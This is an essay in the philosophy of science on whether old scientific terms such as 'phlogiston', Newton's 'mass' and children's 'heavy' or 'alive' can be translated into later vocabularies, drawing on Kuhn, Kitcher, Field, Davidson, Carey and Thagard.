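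Suppose a follower of Priestley writes that a candle burns brightly in dephlogisticated air, and a modern translator replaces "dephlogisticated air" with "oxygen". Both terms refer to the same gas, and both sentences are true. But the follower would infer that the gas fills up with phlogiston as the candle burns, while a modern reader would infer that the flame uses the gas up. The translation preserves reference and truth value but not these inferences. In a sentence about someone's beliefs, it can change the truth value too. Priestley believed that his vessel contained dephlogisticated air, but it would be false, or at least misleading, to say he believed that it contained oxygen as Lavoisier understood it.

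A translator who cared more about preserving inferences could write "takes up oxygen" wherever the text has "gives off phlogiston", and "air with its oxygen used up" for "air saturated with phlogiston". A reader of this version would make most of the right predictions about candles in jars and calxes heated with charcoal. Ladyman (2011), in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism*, argues that the phlogiston theory described some of the world's causal structure correctly, which would explain why the substitution works so well. But the substitution turns false sentences into true ones. For example, it replaces "the candle gives off phlogiston", which is false because there is no phlogiston, with "the candle takes up oxygen", which is true. It also reverses the explanation of burning, from a body breaking down to a body combining with something else.

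Matching truth value alone is a weak standard for a faithful translation. "Metals contain phlogiston" and "metals contain oxygen" are both false, but nobody would translate the first as the second.

None of these versions keeps Priestley's explanation, that the air had lost phlogiston and so had room for it. To keep that explanation, a translator has to leave the word "phlogiston" in the text and tell readers beforehand what it meant. Carey calls this account of the word a translator's gloss. Following Kuhn, she does not count the result as a translation, because the gloss has changed the reader's language.

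### How "dephlogisticated air" sometimes refers to oxygen

A term defined by a non-existent substance can still refer to a real gas. The philosopher Philip Kitcher explained this with the idea of reference potential, which he used in a general account of conceptual change (Kitcher 1982). A community usually has several ways of fixing what a term refers to, such as a definition, a description, or similarity to a known sample. The term's reference potential is the set of all these ways, and the community assumes that they all lead to the same thing. Later scientists may conclude that they lead to different things, or that some lead to nothing.

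"Dephlogisticated air" can refer in at least two ways. The phrase refers to nothing if a chemist means "air from which phlogiston has been removed", but if he means the gas he has just collected in a tube, it refers to oxygen or, Carey adds, sometimes to air enriched with oxygen. Kitcher imagined a conversation between Priestley and another chemist of the time, Henry Cavendish, to show that people whose languages do not match can still communicate. They only need to work out what the other is referring to on each occasion, and most of their other words refer in the same way for both.

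At one stage Kitcher concluded that Priestley's phrase "dephlogisticated air" could be translated differently each time it occurred. A translator would write "oxygen" where Priestley was talking about his sample and "air without phlogiston" where he was relying on the theory. This requires deciding which he was doing each time, and often he was doing both, because he applied the phrase to his sample in the belief that the sample fitted the theoretical description.

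Kuhn objected that this kind of replacement produces "a disjointed text". Suppose Priestley says that the new air is dephlogisticated, that dephlogisticated air readily absorbs phlogiston, and that a candle therefore burns well in the new air. If the translator writes "oxygen" in one sentence and "air without phlogiston" in the next, readers lose the shared term that shows how the steps of the argument connect. Carey explains that using one word in all these cases mattered to Priestley because his theory held that everything dephlogisticated shared an essential property from which its other properties followed.

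Sankey supports this objection by comparing Priestley's term "dephlogisticated air" with the English word "bank". A French translator renders "bank" as *rive* when it means the side of a river and as *banque* when it means a financial institution. This loses nothing, because the two uses share only a spelling. Priestley, however, meant a single substance every time he used "dephlogisticated air". Translating his term in two ways removes his belief that the gas in the tube and the air described by the theory were the same, which is the belief that turned out to be wrong.

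Sankey also proposes a stricter test. A term translates into the language of another theory only if some expression there can have its reference fixed in the same set of ways. "Phlogiston" fails this test because Lavoisier's theory included no substance that is already present in a body and whose escape constitutes burning. Lavoisier did think that burning bodies release something, the "matter of heat" or caloric, but he thought it had been combined with the oxygen gas. Sankey argues that even pointing at a tube of gas does not give Priestley and Lavoisier equivalent terms, because Priestley was pointing at a variety of elemental air and Lavoisier at a distinct element in the form of a gas.

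This test is too strict for some purposes, since someone who only wants to know which tube to use can safely take "dephlogisticated air" to mean oxygen. It also has to apply to communities rather than individuals. Kuhn's *Dubbing and Redubbing* describes two physicists who learn Newton's "mass" differently, one through the law relating force to acceleration and the other through the law of gravity. They apply the word to the same things and accept the same laws, so for ordinary purposes they speak the same language. But if an observation contradicted the theory, each would be more willing to give up the law through which the other had learned the word. Two people can therefore agree on what a word refers to and on every accepted sentence and still differ in some of their inferences, without anyone noticing until something goes wrong.

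### Can reference stay fixed while theories change?

Hilary Putnam and other philosophers defended a causal theory of reference, which makes reference depend less on what speakers believe. On this view, people name a substance by pointing to a sample, and the name then applies to anything of the same kind. The word "gold" referred to the element with atomic number 79 long before anyone knew about atoms. If this holds for scientific terms in general, a translator can keep the reference of old words, and therefore the truth values of most old sentences, however much the theories have changed.

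Kuhn accepts that the causal theory comes very close to working for gold, but argues that it fails for water, Putnam's main example. Putnam claimed that "water" referred to H₂O in both 1750 and 1950. But ice and steam are also H₂O, and chemists in 1750 did not count them as water because they regarded being liquid as essential to it. We can still describe what they meant as H₂O in its liquid state, but this description uses two properties, so we must ask which of them are essential, a question the causal theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

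Theoretical terms present a further difficulty. Nobody could point to phlogiston, so a causal theorist might say that the word referred to whatever is responsible for burning, which would mean it referred to oxygen all along. Sankey objects that theoretical terms could then hardly ever fail to refer, yet scientists often conclude that they do fail. The description of how phlogiston was supposed to act must therefore help determine what the word refers to.

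Critics often take Kuhn's position to depend on the opposite theory, that a definition completely fixes the meaning of a scientific term, so any change in the definition changes what the term is about. McDowell (2025) disputes this reading. The example of the two physicists supports him, because they share a word but not a definition.

### Local incommensurability and learning the old language

"Phlogiston" is hard to translate partly because explaining it requires the words "principle" and "element", and "element" then covered many things we no longer count as elements. These words help define one another and chemists learned them together, so a translator cannot replace them one at a time. This incommensurability is local, because chemists on both sides went on using words such as "mercury", "candle" and "vessel" in much the same way.

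According to *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability* (1993), Kuhn first used "incommensurability" for differences in method and observation as well as in concepts. He then restricted it to differences in meaning, and finally to translation failure between small groups of terms. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, he equates incommensurability with untranslatability. By translation he means following a manual that gives, for each context, a string of words that can replace the original without changing its truth value, which is narrower than what professional translators do.

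Kuhn holds that with enough imagination and effort, a speaker of one language can understand anything said in another, even sentences that can't be translated. To do so, the speaker has to learn the other language, and someone who becomes bilingual may still be unable to translate between the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn had earlier described the historian's work as a special kind of translation but later withdrew that description.

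Kuhn's evidence came from reading old texts. A historian finds passages by a capable scientist that seem to make no sense. Sometimes the scientist has made a mistake, but more often, Kuhn says, the historian has read a few connected words in their modern sense. In Aristotle, the word that translators render as "motion" covers every change from one state to another, including growth, not only change of place. In Max Planck's papers before 1907, an "energy element" was a mental division of a continuous range of energy, not yet an indivisible unit. Once the historian reads these words in their older senses, many of the puzzling passages become clear together.

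A historian can add old scientific terms to modern English and teach them to readers. Kuhn warns that speakers must then keep the two vocabularies separate and always know which one they are using. Someone who has learned to say "dephlogisticated air" as Priestley did cannot treat it as another name for a gas in modern chemistry, because the term presupposes a theory that modern chemistry rejects.

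On Kuhn's account, a translator can report an old belief faithfully only if the reader first learns some of the old language, because the words the reader already has cannot express the whole belief. A translator who cannot explain the old terms has to choose which standards of faithfulness to give up.

### Feyerabend's stronger thesis

Paul Feyerabend and Thomas Kuhn both introduced the word "incommensurable" into the debate in 1962. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* (1983), Kuhn recalls that he used the word more broadly, but that Feyerabend made more sweeping claims. Both held that when terms such as "mass" or "element" change meaning from one theory to another, one theory's vocabulary cannot define all the terms of the other.

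Feyerabend and Kuhn differ mainly in how far they think a change of theory spreads through its vocabulary. Khalidi (1998), in *Incommensurability in cognitive guise*, traces Feyerabend's position to the view that a theory's general principles help determine the meaning of every term in it. For example, classical mechanics assumes that signals can travel at any speed, and relativity denies this. Feyerabend concluded that no basic descriptive term of classical celestial mechanics could be incorporated into general relativity. He thought that real alternatives to a theory "disagree everywhere if they disagree at a finite number of points". Kuhn thought that a change of theory alters one cluster of terms and leaves most of the vocabulary in place.

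Feyerabend thought that theories could still be compared despite this. He called two theories incommensurable when neither the theories nor their predictions are logically related, so that a prediction from one can neither agree with nor contradict a prediction from the other. Experiments could still favour one of them. His example was Brownian motion, the random movement of small particles in a fluid, which the theory of molecular motion predicted and the older theory of heat could not explain. He also applied his thesis only to very general theories, and accepted that one person could use both sets of concepts on different occasions, though not in the same argument.

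The difference from Kuhn matters a great deal for translation. A gloss has to use words that both sides already share, so if two theories share no descriptive terms, no gloss can be written, and the reader would have to learn the whole language from the beginning. The chemists' dispute fits Kuhn's version better. Lavoisier could learn from Priestley how to make the new gas, which would be hard to explain if the two men had no descriptive vocabulary in common.

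### Newton's "mass"

"Phlogiston" refers to nothing, and that makes it an extreme case. Newton's "mass" is more difficult in one respect, because later physics supplies two good candidates for what it refers to. Relativity distinguishes a body's rest mass, *m*₀, which is the same for every observer, from its relativistic mass,

*m* = *m*₀ / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *v* is the body's speed and *c* the speed of light. A body with a rest mass of 1 kg that is moving at 0.6*c* has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg.

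Newtonians held that momentum is mass times velocity and that a body's mass does not depend on its speed. In relativity, no single quantity satisfies both claims. Relativistic mass satisfies the first, and rest mass satisfies the second. The body in the example has a momentum of 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75, in units of kilograms times the speed of light, but its rest mass times its velocity is only 0.6.

The philosopher Hartry Field argued in 1973 that nothing about Newton's use of the word "mass" settles whether he was referring to relativistic mass or rest mass. The two are nearly equal at the speeds Newton could study. For a body moving as fast as the Earth does around the Sun, about 30 km per second, they differ by about five parts in a billion. Field concluded that Newton's "mass" partially referred to each. This differs from Kitcher's account, in which different occurrences of a word refer to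 different things, because Field held that a single occurrence can partially refer to both.

Field then gave a rule for the truth of Newtonian sentences. A sentence is true if it is true on both readings of "mass", false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. "The Sun has more mass than the Earth" is therefore true. "Momentum is mass times velocity" and "mass does not depend on velocity" are neither true nor false, because each is true on only one reading. No single reading makes both true, so joining them with "and" gives a false sentence, even though neither part is false.

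This result is more exact than saying Newton was roughly right, and it explains why no single replacement for "mass" will work. Always translating it as "rest mass" makes the sentence about momentum false, and always translating it as "relativistic mass" makes the sentence about velocity false. The rule can also handle undifferentiated concepts. If "degree of heat" refers partly to heat and partly to temperature, then "its degree of heat is rising" would be neither true nor false of melting ice.

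However, the rule evaluates only one divided word and assumes that the rest of the sentence translates. Kuhn would question this assumption in the case of relativity. He thought the most important change from Newton to Einstein was in the words for space and time, and that it spread from there into mechanics. "Velocity" would then need the same treatment as "mass". The rule also does not preserve reasoning. A Newtonian could argue from both claims about mass without seeing a conflict between them, but a reader who has been told that they cannot both be true would not follow the argument.

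### Davidson's argument that there are no untranslatable schemes

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, attacked the idea that people might think in terms that do not translate into ours. He pointed out that Kuhn describes how things were before a scientific revolution in "our post-revolutionary idiom". Davidson suggested that if Kuhn can do this, the old concepts cannot differ from ours as deeply as it sounds. *Davidson on the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (2011) divides his argument into numbered premises.

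1. A conceptual scheme goes with a language, and languages that translate into each other can express the same scheme. So two schemes differ only if translation between their languages fails, either completely or in part.
2. If it fails completely, we still need some reason to regard the other party as having a language at all. The usual reason is that the language either organises or fits something neutral, such as experience or the world.
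3. People can only organise something that has parts, as they organise a wardrobe by arranging the clothes in it. A language that organises objects or experiences we recognise must be able to distinguish some of them as we do, and to that extent we could translate it.
4. To say that a theory fits all the evidence is only to say that it is true. A different scheme would then be one that is largely true but that we cannot translate.
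5. We do not understand truth in a language apart from translation. Davidson relies here on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a definition of truth to yield sentences such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", where the second half translates the German. A true but untranslatable language therefore makes no sense, and neither does complete failure of translation.
6. If translation fails only in part, we have to work out what speakers mean and what they believe at the same time, from the sentences they accept. We can do this only by assuming that they are right about most things. When they accept a sentence that we reject, we can credit them with a different belief or a different concept, and nothing decides between these.
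7. Neither kind of failure, then, gives a clear sense to the claim that two schemes differ.

Putnam made the related charge in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that it is incoherent to tell readers that Galileo's concepts were incommensurable with ours and then describe them at length. He argued that if we could not translate what past scientists said, we would have no grounds for treating them as thinkers rather than creatures that only made noises. Lufrano and Vidal observe that Putnam's argument assumes a close connection between incommensurability and total relativism.

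Kuhn replied to Putnam that describing a concept at length is not translating it. A historian who spends several pages on "phlogiston" is teaching readers to use a word that their language lacked. A word with an English equivalent would not need those pages, which supports Kuhn's claim. We can still learn what past scientists meant, so their words are not mere noise to us even when we can't translate them.

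Davidson's premises 2 to 5 concern complete failure of translation, but Kuhn's later position requires only that a few groups of terms cannot be translated, while many terms around them can. Sankey makes the same point by treating a theory's vocabulary as a small part of a natural language. It may be impossible to translate one theory's vocabulary into another's, even though English as a whole can include both. Premise 5 also looks doubtful because a bilingual person can tell when a sentence would count as true in the old language without having a modern sentence to put in its place.

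Davidson could answer that once English has acquired the word "phlogiston", it translates Priestley perfectly well. The two sides then disagree mainly about whether a language that has gained new words is still the same language. Kuhn would answer that the added words remain separate from the old ones. In practice, on both views, the reader has to learn something before Priestley's sentences can mean to him what they meant to Priestley.

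Premise 6 is a more serious threat, because if it is true, we could never tell a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs. Kuhn's evidence against it is a pattern he found in old texts. An unfamiliar belief usually appears as a sentence that we understand and consider false, while an unfamiliar concept appears as a group of sentences that seem senseless until we reinterpret a few words, and then become clear together. Smith and colleagues' tests for an undifferentiated concept rely on a different pattern, in how children apply a word across many tasks. This evidence isn't proof, since an interpreter could always credit the speaker with enough strange beliefs instead. But the interpreter would have to add more of them for each new passage or task, when a single difference in concept would explain them all.

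### Khalidi's objection to the psychologists

Khalidi thinks that the psychologists gave up on ordinary interpretation too early. He argues that adult words can describe most of what the children in Carey's interviews about living things think. The boy who denied that worms have babies may just have held a false belief about worms, as Carey had allowed. A child who calls the sun alive may have our concept of being active and attach the wrong word to it. Khalidi makes an exception for "dead". There may be no way to say whether a child means "no longer living" or "never alive", so an interpreter may have to coin a word. But he thinks one new word among many familiar ones does not make two languages incommensurable, and he sees no reason why the words connected with it must change too.

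Khalidi responds in a similar way to an argument by Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who studied children's first words at around 18 months. One child said "gone" while looking for a peg to fill a hole in a board, although no such peg existed. Gopnik argued that such words express concepts that adults lack, tied to the child's own plans and actions. Khalidi replies that the child may have our concept of disappearance but a different theory of what disappears and where it goes. He also notes that psychologists often say children overextend a concept, or apply it too widely, which makes sense only if child and adult share the concept.

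His reading of "baby" is reasonable, but "active" works less well for "alive". It fits what children say about the sun, but tables are not active, and the children did not offer them as examples of things that are not alive. According to Carey, a child asking whether the sun is alive is asking whether it is active, real or present, as opposed to dead, imaginary or absent. No adult word covers all of that. If "alive" needs a new word as well as "dead", the interpreter already has a small cluster of new words.

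These examples rest on Khalidi's general view that concepts are something we attribute to people in order to make sense of them. On this view, we share a concept with someone whenever our best interpretation of them uses one of our words for one of theirs. Since we either use the word or do not, sharing is all or nothing. Carey believes that concepts can differ by degrees. Khalidi objects that if the child's concept of a baby only partly overlapped with ours, we could not say that we disagree with the child about worms, and that we have no logic of partial contradiction to use instead.

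Field's rule partly answers this, because it determines exactly which sentences are true, false or neither when a word's reference is divided between two quantities. Khalidi's view also makes it hard to ask whether a translation is faithful. If the translator makes the concept shared by choosing one of our words for it, there is no earlier match to check that choice against. The choice can be revised only in favor of a better interpretation of everything the speaker says and does.

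Khalidi's method gives a less reassuring result for the steel and aluminium blocks and the Florentine experiments, which he does not discuss. An interpreter who reads "degree of heat" as "temperature" cannot put the remaining differences down to false beliefs, because the Florentines had no belief relating heat to temperature that could explain the passages where this reading fails. Neither "temperature" nor "amount of heat" captures what they thought. Khalidi gives the same reason for coining a word for the child's "dead", so by his method the interpreter would have to coin one here too and explain to readers how to use it.

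## Kinds of conceptual change and what each does to translation

A two-year-old who calls both collies and poodles "dogs" has one word where an adult has several. The Florentines likewise had one term, "degree of heat", where later physicists had more than one. Nobody needs to coin a word to report what the child says, because adults still use "dog" for the whole group. But no physicist after Black has a use for "degree of heat" in the Florentine sense, so reporting what the Florentines said requires a new word.

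Psychologists often distinguish conceptual change from ordinary learning, which adds to a person's concepts without restructuring them. diSessa and Sherin (1998) call this the standard model in *What changes in conceptual change* and argue against it. The distinction is too coarse for translation, because some changes make translation much harder than others do, and a change may block translation in one direction but not the other.

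### When one vocabulary can express another's concept

We can treat a concept as a function that gives each case a label. "Dog" gives the label "yes" to a collie and "no" to a cat. A vocabulary is a list of these functions, *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, and we describe a case *x* by listing the labels they give it, *D*(*x*) = (*v*₁(*x*), …, *v*ₙ(*x*)). The vocabulary can express another concept *c* if some rule *g* turns each case's description into *c*'s label for that case, so that *c*(*x*) = *g*(*D*(*x*)) for every *x*.

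Such a rule *g* exists exactly when any two cases with the same description also get the same label from *c*. If two cases share a description but *c* labels them differently, *g* would have to give one description two labels, which no function can do. If there is no such pair, *g* can give each description the label that *c* gives to any case fitting it.

The direct translator that Christiano and colleagues hope for is a rule of this kind, which maps states of the machine's model to human labels. A model that recorded what is at every point in space would pass the test for any human concept that depends only on physical arrangement, because two situations alike at every point cannot differ in where the diamond is. A model can therefore pass easily, and passing shows that a rule exists, but not how long the rule is or how anyone would find it.

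The result also depends on which cases we include. If all heavy things were dense and all light things were not, "heavy" would work as a translation of "dense" until someone made a large block of aluminium, which is heavy but not dense. The test also checks only whether labels match, which bears on reference and truth value. It does not cover what a speaker infers from a label or how the label is used in explanations, so a poor translation can pass.

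### Added detail

Chemists used the concept of carbon long before anyone knew that carbon has several isotopes. All have six protons, but carbon-12 has six neutrons and carbon-14 has eight. The two form the same chemical bonds, but carbon-14 is heavier and decays, with half of any sample gone in about 5,700 years.

An old sentence about carbon translates into the new vocabulary without loss. The rule *g* gives every carbon isotope the label "carbon", and the old explanation of diamond, as carbon in which each atom bonds to four others, still holds. The test fails in the other direction, because two atoms with the old label "carbon" can have different isotope labels. If a translator writes "carbon" for "carbon-14", the sentence about decay becomes false. But the translator can instead write "a rare, heavier sort of carbon that slowly turns into nitrogen", which an older chemist could understand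 without giving up anything important he meant by "carbon".

According to Carol Smith's encyclopedia article *Conceptual Change*, the defining feature of this sort of learning is that the general category survives and new subcategories fit into the existing structure. Carey uses the example of dogs and their breeds, though she thinks a two-year-old's concept of a dog differs from an adult's for other reasons.

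The discovery of isotopes added detail to the concept of carbon, but it also forced chemists to drop the nineteenth-century idea that each element has its own atomic weight. If chemists had treated atomic weight as what makes an atom carbon, they would have had to say that carbon-14 was something else, and the old concept might not have survived. Whether a discovery only adds detail to a concept therefore depends on which properties people treated as essential to it, and we can't learn that from a list of the things the concept applied to.

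### Two concepts merged into one

Coalescence merges concepts that people once held apart. Aristotle distinguished natural motion, such as that of a falling stone, from violent motion, such as that of a thrown stone. Later physicists saw no real difference and treated the two as one.

If one concept of motion had simply replaced two, an Aristotelian could express it as "natural or violent motion", and the phrase would fit every case. But he would still not see what the two kinds have in common, and the phrase would strike him as a list of two unlike things. Carol Smith stresses that, before such a merger, people regard the original concepts as fundamentally different, and that the properties that will define the merged concept are essential to neither. According to Carey, preschool children are in this position with animals and plants. They think of plants as inactive, like rocks, and consider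 it nonsense to say that a plant eats or has babies. A child can say "animals and plants" without having the adult's concept of a living thing, which appears only by about age 10.

Suppose two stones pass a window at the same speed, one dropped from the roof and the other thrown down from the floor above. Newton's laws describe their motion in the same way from then on. An Aristotelian would say that the thrower's force had contributed to the motion of one and not the other. A description that gives only the stones' present positions, speeds and forces cannot express this difference, so a translator of the Aristotelian's sentence has to add their histories. The phrases "falling by itself" and "moving because someone threw it" are enough to identify which stone is meant. But neither phrase appears in Newton's laws, and a modern reader would not infer from "falling by itself" that the stone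 is moving toward its natural place, as an Aristotelian would.

Historical mergers are more complicated than this. On Carol Smith's account, Newton united falling, projectile and planetary motion as *accelerated* motion. This category leaves out some motions that Aristotle's two kinds included. For example, a cart that a horse pulls along a straight road at constant speed is in violent motion for Aristotle, but for Newton it is not accelerating. The merger came with a new division between uniform and accelerated motion, and Smith holds that mergers and divisions usually support one another.

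### A property that turns out to be a relation

Before Newton, weight was a property that a body had by itself. Afterwards it was a relation between the body and whatever attracts it. The old concept takes one input and can be written *w*(*x*). The new one takes two,

*W*(*x*, *p*) = *m*(*x*) × *g*(*p*),

where *m*(*x*) is the mass of the body and *g*(*p*) the strength of gravity at the place *p*. (This *g* is the physicist's symbol, not the translation rule.) A stone with a mass of 10 kg weighs about 98 newtons on Earth and about 16 on the Moon.

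A translator of old texts about weight only has to add the missing location. An old merchant's claim that "this sack weighs twice as much as that one" stays true with "here on Earth" added, because gravity at sea level varies by only about half a percent between the equator and the poles. A modern reader will draw the same conclusions as the merchant about carrying the sack and paying for it, but will lose the merchant's explanation if the merchant thought that heaviness came from the sack alone.

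New sentences are harder to translate. A reader with the old concept would conclude from "The stone weighs a sixth as much on the Moon" that most of the stone had gone missing, when only its weight has changed. The old sentence "a stone keeps its weight wherever you take it" is also hard to translate, because it is false of weight as Newton understood it but true of mass. So people used the old concept in some cases where we would now use mass and in others where we would now use weight.

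The older idea that weight is intrinsic to an object was still common among students in a 1988 study, which Chi describes in *Three Types of Conceptual Change*. The students wrote computer programs that expressed their own ideas about motion. Yet they also thought of gravity as something outside the object that pulls on it.

### One concept where later there are two

According to Johnson and Carey's *Knowledge enrichment and conceptual change in folkbiology* (1998), differentiation is perhaps the most common form of conceptual change. They count a differentiation as conceptual change only if the undifferentiated parent concept plays no role in the later theory. One of their examples is Galileo's separation of average from instantaneous velocity. Suppose one cart covers 100 metres at a steady 5 metres per second, while another starts from rest and speeds up evenly, reaching 8 metres per second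 at the finishing line. The first takes 20 seconds and the second 25. The second cart is faster at the finishing line, but the first is faster over the whole course. Someone with a single concept of "faster" has reason to give both answers when asked which cart is faster.

Children's use of "heavy" shows how this affects translation. The table lists four of the metal blocks that Smith and colleagues used, and "heavy" here means above 200 g. The last two columns give the answers of an idealised child who has one concept for both weight and density, and answers by whichever of them the question brings to mind.

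| Block | Weight | Density | Is it heavy? (asked about lifting) | Is it heavy? (asked about the material) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large steel, 715 g | heavy | dense | yes | yes |
| Large aluminium, 263 g | heavy | not dense | yes | no |
| Small steel, 148 g | light | dense | no | yes |
| Small aluminium, 54 g | light | not dense | no | no |

The adult concepts of weight and density can't be expressed in terms of each other, because the two large blocks are both heavy but differ in density, and the two steel blocks are both dense but differ in weight. The block alone doesn't determine whether the child's word applies, since the large aluminium block and the small steel one each get both a "yes" and a "no".

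It becomes a function once we count the question as part of the case. Write 1 for yes and 0 for no, let *w* and *d* record whether the block is heavy and whether it is dense, and let *q* be 1 when the question is about lifting and 0 when it is about the material. The child's answer is

*h*(*w*, *d*, *q*) = *qw* + (1 − *q*)*d*.

An adult who has both concepts and notices the question can predict all eight answers. Real children answer less consistently, but the adult can allow for that too. If weight decides the answer with probability *p*, the child will say "yes" to the large aluminium block with probability *p* and to the small steel one with probability 1 − *p*, while the answers about the other two blocks do not depend on *p*. In the experiments, many children tended to judge by weight even when the task was about density, which corresponds to a high *p*.

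The adult still has no word that means what the child means. "Heavy", "dense", "heavy and dense" and "heavy or dense" each match six of the eight answers. No word that describes only the block can do better, because the child gives both answers about two of the blocks, and any such word must be wrong once about each of them. The full formula predicts all eight answers, but it does not express what the child thinks. It mentions the question, when the child was talking about the block, and it uses the distinction between weight and density, which the child does not draw.

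An adult can recover a two-year-old's concept of "dog" by grouping the breeds back together, but cannot recover a child's concept of "heavy" by joining the adult concepts "heavy" and "dense" with "and" or "or".

Individual sentences may translate from new concepts into old ones. If we first draw the child's attention to materials, "steel is heavier than aluminium" will convey something about density. But if a sentence uses both concepts, such as "the aluminium block is heavier, but the steel one is denser", the child will take it to mean that the aluminium block is both heavier and less heavy. Explaining the difference between weight and density requires sentences like this, so the adult cannot simply explain it in the child's own terms.

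### Kinds that cut across each other

In Ptolemy's astronomy, the planets circle the Earth and include the Sun and Moon. In the astronomy that followed Copernicus, the Sun is a star, the Moon is a satellite and the Earth is a planet. The change moves the Sun out of the kind that includes Mars and into the kind that includes Sirius. If only these kind terms are available, a body's label in one scheme doesn't always determine its label in the other, so the function test fails in both directions.

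Ignoring this leads to absurd results. If "planet" has Ptolemy's meaning, the Copernican sentence "planets travel around the Sun" implies that the Sun travels around itself. Likewise, "planets travel around the Earth" implies that the Earth travels around itself if "planet" has the Copernican meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore calls the Copernican sentence incoherent in Ptolemaic vocabulary.

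Kuhn (1990), in *The Road Since Structure*, traced such failures to a rule about words for kinds of thing. Under this rule, which he called the no-overlap principle, two kinds may not share members unless one contains the other. All dogs are mammals, so "dog" and "mammal" may overlap, but no dog is also a cat and no gold ring is also a silver ring. If people came across a dog that was also a cat, they would have to redesign part of their classification rather than just add a word. Kuhn suggests the platypus as a more realistic example. By the same rule, a modern astronomer cannot add Ptolemy's kind "planet" to her own kinds, since it shares Mars with her planets but also includes the Sun and leaves out the Earth.

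A modern translator can replace Ptolemy's word for "planets" with a list. "The Sun, the Moon, Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn travel around the Earth" is good modern English, refers to the right bodies, and is false, as the original is. A follower of Ptolemy could likewise understand, and reject, the claim that Mercury, Venus, the Earth and the rest travel around the Sun. The lists work because both sides share names for most of the individual bodies. But they leave out the idea that the listed bodies are of one kind, which was the reason for expecting them to behave alike.

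Kuhn's rule is also too strict as a description of science. McDonough (2003), in *A Rosa Multiflora by Any Other Name*, points out that chemists classify elements both as metals, semimetals and nonmetals and by their columns in the periodic table, and that these classifications cut across each other. Similarly, strong electrolytes include both acids and bases, and only some carnivores are mammals. The philosopher Ian Hacking, who defended a version of the rule, had noticed that "poison" includes both arsenic, a mineral, and hemlock, a vegetable. He denied that poison is a scientific kind because there is only so much to learn about poisons as such. McDonough answers that this argument doesn't rule out metals and halogens, which are scientific kinds if anything is. He would allow kinds to overlap within a science and apply the rule only to kinds from two rival sciences.

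The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason, on Kuhn's behalf, why overlap is harmful between rival kinds: their different laws create conflicting expectations about the things they share. A wolf can be both a mammal and a carnivore because our expectations of mammals and carnivores don't conflict. Mars cannot be a planet in both senses because it would have to circle both the Earth and the Sun.

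On this reading, overlap alone does not prevent translation, and one of Kuhn's examples looks weaker. He says that "the cat sat on the mat" has no French equivalent, because French divides floor coverings into *tapis*, *paillasson*, *carpette* and others, and no single French sentence is true in exactly the same situations as the English one. This is inconvenient for a translator, but no law about mats conflicts with a law about *tapis*, so a French speaker could borrow the English word without giving anything up.

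### Several changes at once

When a change only merges kinds, the new vocabulary has no word for the old distinction, and when it only splits a kind, the old vocabulary has no word for the new distinction. When a change does both, each vocabulary lacks a distinction that the other has. Suppose the old vocabulary sorts four cases as {A}, {B} and {C, D}, and the new one sorts them as {A, B}, {C} and {D}. The old vocabulary can express {A, B} as "A or B" but can't pick out C, while the new one can express {C, D} as "C or D" but can't pick out A. McDonough uses sets like these to illustrate conflicting classifications, although no kind here partly overlaps another and all of them would fit into a single tree. Translation can thus fail in both directions even when Kuhn's rule holds.

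Carey says that incommensurability arises from simultaneous differentiations and coalescences of this kind. She does not think it requires a word like "phlogiston", which refers to nothing, and she admits that she knows of no such word in children's speech. Newton's mechanics has no such word from Einstein's point of view, and neither does the Florentine theory of heat from the point of view of its successor. The core concepts are related to one another differently in the old and new theories.

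Her main example is the group of concepts around "alive". Between the ages of about 4 and 10, children learn to distinguish dead things from inanimate ones and to group animals and plants together as living things. They first understand "eat" and "breathe" as things a person does, like playing or having a bath, and later as processes that keep a body going. They also stop thinking of death as a separation, after which the dead live on somewhere else, and come to see it as the breakdown of the body.

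Carey's recorded conversations with her daughter Eliza show what happens when an adult tries to translate one word of the group. At about three and a half, Eliza said her toy bear was dead, was puzzled by this, and decided the bear was "in between alive and dead". A little later she said, "Isn't it funny—statues aren't alive but you can still see them?" Her grandfather was not alive, and she could not see him. Her mother explained that people and animals are first alive and then dead, but that things like chairs are never alive and so cannot die. Eliza agreed, and added that it was funny you could still see tables and chairs, since they weren't alive.

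The explanation was correct and contained only words that Eliza used. It left her with more puzzles because "not alive" still included being absent, as her grandfather was. To separate inanimate from dead, she would have needed a different idea of death, which required some idea of what a body does to stay alive. One family's conversations cannot establish how children in general think, but they fit the interviews that Carey reports from other studies, and they show why repairing one word at a time may not be enough.

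### Thagard's scale and Chi's basic categories

Others have graded conceptual changes by different standards. Thagard (1990), in *Concepts and conceptual change*, argued that such changes come in degrees and amount to more than revising beliefs. Bozdag and De Benedetto (2022), in *Taking Up Thagard's Challenge*, set out the scale he later developed. He pictured a person's concepts as a network, with links that say that one thing is a kind of another, a part of it or an instance of it, or that state a rule about it. The changes run from the mildest to the most radical:

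1. adding an instance ("that blob in the distance is a whale");
2. adding a rule ("whales eat sardines");
3. adding a part ("whales have spleens");
4. adding a kind ("a dolphin is a kind of whale");
5. adding a concept, such as "narwhal";
6. collapsing a distinction between kinds, as Darwin did with species and varieties;
7. moving a concept to another branch, as when Darwin placed humans among the animals;
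8. changing the principle behind the whole tree, as when Darwin classified by descent instead of by form.

Thagard claimed that formal theories of belief revision, which add and remove beliefs one at a time, could handle only the first two changes on the list. Bozdag and De Benedetto built a system that revises the concept network itself and reproduces every change on the list except the last. In their system, a well-formed network has only one path from each concept to the top of the tree, which rules out overlapping kinds much as Kuhn does.

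The scale measures how much of a conceptual network has to change, which is a poor guide to how much a translation will lose. Reclassifying whales from fish to mammals is a change of branch, near the radical end of the scale. Yet "whale" refers to the same animals before and after, and most old sentences about their size, habits and whereabouts need no translation. Differentiation, on the other hand, can look mild. ISSS's *Conceptual Changes (Thagard)* reproduces a passage in which Thagard describes it as making a distinction that produces two kinds of things. This description fits collies and poodles as well as it fits heat and temperature, so it doesn't show whether the parent concept remains in use after the distinction is made.

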